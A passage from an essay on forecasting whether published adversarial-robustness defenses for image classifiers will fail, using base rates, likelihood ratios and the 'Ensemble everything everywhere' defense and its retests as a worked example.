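A new input transformation starts with a smoothed failure rate of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If its attack fails the test, the odds rise to 21.6 to 1, or 96%. If the attack passes, they drop to 2.7 to 1, or 73%. The test result changes the estimate more for a new version of adversarial training, where the 22% starting rate would rise to 40% or fall to 8%.

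Some published accuracy figures for screening tools can't be used in the formula. Talluri reports that a newer tool was right about gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That percentage would be lower in a sample where masking was rarer, so it is not a likelihood ratio.

If a paper reports an impossible number, that number is wrong no matter how often similar defenses fail. For example, Carlini pointed out that Sabre's reported accuracy at a budget of 0.5 could not be right.

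### The size of the fall, and the date

Since falls tend to be either small or very large, it is better to predict two outcomes and attach the probabilities to them.

If the claim holds, the defense should lose about 3 points, as with most adversarial training. If it fails, accuracy should fall to that of the same model without the new component. For a component added to an ordinary network, that is close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the defenses of this type that the 2018 and 2020 teams broke kept between 0% and 15% accuracy. The purifier by Yoon et al. kept 33.7%, so this range can be too low. For a component added to an adversarially trained network, accuracy should fall to that network's own retested level, often 45% to 55%.

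In the list of dated breaks, the longest a defense lasted was 17 months, so 17 months after first publication is a reasonable point at which the lack of a published break might begin to count as evidence that a defense works. How much it counts depends on $q$, the chance that an outsider would have tested a false claim of this kind and published the break by then. The lack of a published break multiplies the odds of failure by $1-q$.

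Outsiders test 5% to 11% of defenses, so $q$ is at most about 0.11 for a typical paper. After 17 months without a published break, a failure estimate of 81% would fall to 80%. If the defense is famous and several teams are known to have tried to break it, $q$ might be 0.8 (a guess), and the same estimate would fall to about 47%.

Carlini and colleagues expect an agent that solved their benchmark to produce research-quality breaks without human help. If people routinely ran such agents on new defenses and published failed attacks as well as successful ones, a few weeks without a published break could be stronger evidence for a defense than 17 months is now.

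### A case with a known outcome

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) posted the defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* on 8 August 2024, and attackers later retested it, so it can serve as a trial case. I made the choices below knowing the result, so this example demonstrates the arithmetic more than it tests it.

The defense gives a network four versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It also takes a prediction from each of the network's intermediate layers. An attack that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the earlier layers still predicting a dog.

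Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine the predictions with CrossMax, a method based on auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. CrossMax subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class from all the scores for that class. It then uses the median or third-highest score for each class, so one overconfident predictor can't decide the result. The best version combines three networks of this kind.

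Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. The best models on RobustBench, which both used adversarial training, had 73.71% and 42.67%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop.

The defense transforms inputs, adds randomness and builds an ensemble, so the starting rate comes from those three rows of the table above. Attackers broke 21 of the 25 defenses in them, which smooths to 22/27, or 81%. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested ensembles of input transformations with adaptive attacks and found less robustness than expected. It is an even closer match, but adding it would barely change the rate. Dividing the odds of failure by four gives 52%, so the range is 52% to 81%.

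The paper's results table includes accuracies lower than its headline figures. For the best CIFAR-100 model, the headline accuracy is 48.16%, but the lowest accuracy listed after any stage of AutoAttack is 37.32%. The difference is probably because the random noise changed when the model classified the finished images again. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points. All the final tests used AutoAttack's version for randomized models, which DiffPure had shown can be a poor guide to those models' robustness.

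However, attacks on the model produced changes that people could recognize as features of the target class, which suggests that its gradients carried real information. I leave this finding out of the estimate because I know of no measured ratio for it.

The retesters later ran the planted-example test on the original attack, which scored only 60%. Anyone with the public code could have run this test in August. Applying the ratio of 2.4 raises the range to 73–91%.

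The claim would probably fail. If it did, accuracy would drop to between 0% and 15%, because the underlying network had only ordinary training. The absence of a published successful attack would begin to count as evidence for the claim in January 2026.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) published a retest of the multi-resolution self-ensemble defense in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* on 22 November, 106 days after the defense appeared. They reported accuracy near zero, but their attack had a bug. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's altered image and allowed another 8/255 of change, so the changes could add up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured changes of about 31/255 after four rounds and up to 160/255 in all. Two of the retesters acknowledged the mistake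 in December.

The corrected version, from February 2025, has the title *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim, best model | 72% | 48% |
| Claimed accuracy that the retest starts from | 62% | 48% |
| Predicted accuracy if the claim was false | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| First retest, with the bug | Near zero | Near zero |
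| Corrected retest | 11% | 14% |

The corrected figures come from testing the model in the public code on 100 images, so its true CIFAR-100 accuracy under this attack could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. Fort says that the public code was a quick demonstration and that his full model is much stronger. When he ran a correctly limited attack on a full model, he got a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. His August paper reported 46.29% for that type of model, so if "over 20%" means a little over, his own result also refutes the claim. That was on 22 January 2025, which arguably makes it the first valid break, five and a half months after the paper.

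Fort also objects that some of the successful attacks changed what the picture shows. At a lecture, he showed an audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people agreed with the model's "wrong" answer. Two images can't show how common this is, but if it is common, part of the measured fall does not reflect model errors.

The prediction was correct, but a forecast that every defense fails would have been correct too. Distinguishing the two approaches would require dozens of forecasts recorded in advance, including some for defenses that survive.

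### Where the estimate goes wrong

The comparison group can be too broad or too narrow. In the selected retests, 36 of 38 papers were broken, so using them all as the comparison group gives any new defense an estimated failure rate above 90%. That includes a new version of adversarial training, for which a group of only adversarial training defenses gives 22%. Nobody had retested an ensemble of one network's layers before 2024, so a group limited to such defenses would have been empty until then, and an empty group gives an estimate of 50%.

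A defense's label can also put it in the wrong group. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version of their defense with light adversarial training. The same network with adversarial training but no ensembling reached only 47%, so 31 points of the claim depended on the ensembling. This version should be grouped with other ensembling defenses, because grouping it with adversarial training would make the 78% look fairly safe.

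A second error is to count each failed attack that a defense paper reports as separate evidence. Suppose a reader thinks each failure halves the odds that the claim is false, and a paper reports four. The estimate would drop from 81% to about 21%. But if the defense hides its gradient, every attack that follows the gradient fails for the same reason, so four such failures are little more evidence than one. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented defenses whose papers had already reported adaptive attacks. Warning signs can overlap in the same way. A low score on the planted-example test and an indicator showing that the attack stopped too early may come from the same fault, and multiplying both ratios would count it twice.

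Two months without a published break is almost no evidence that a defense is robust. In October 2024, the ensemble defense had been public for that long with no published break, and it was broken within weeks.

Letting a high starting rate settle the matter is also a mistake. In late 2017, all seven of the first detection papers had been broken, so a reader who used them as the comparison group would have given Madry and colleagues' adversarial training an 89% chance of failing (odds of 8 to 1), but it held. Passing the planted-example test would have lowered the estimate to 71%. If a capable outside team that breaks nine in ten false claims had then tried and failed to break the defense, the estimate would have dropped to about 19%, assuming the two results are independent, which they wouldn't quite be. A good defense can therefore overcome its group's bad record, but only if somebody tests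 it.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense paper to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by pointing to a faulty line without proving the theorem false. Similarly, a flawed evaluation is enough reason not to rely on a defense, but it doesn't show that the defense is useless. If a defense has an estimated 90% chance of failing, it is usually sensible to spend a few hours attacking it before deciding whether to rely on it. Carlini needed about two and a half hours for the attack he recorded.
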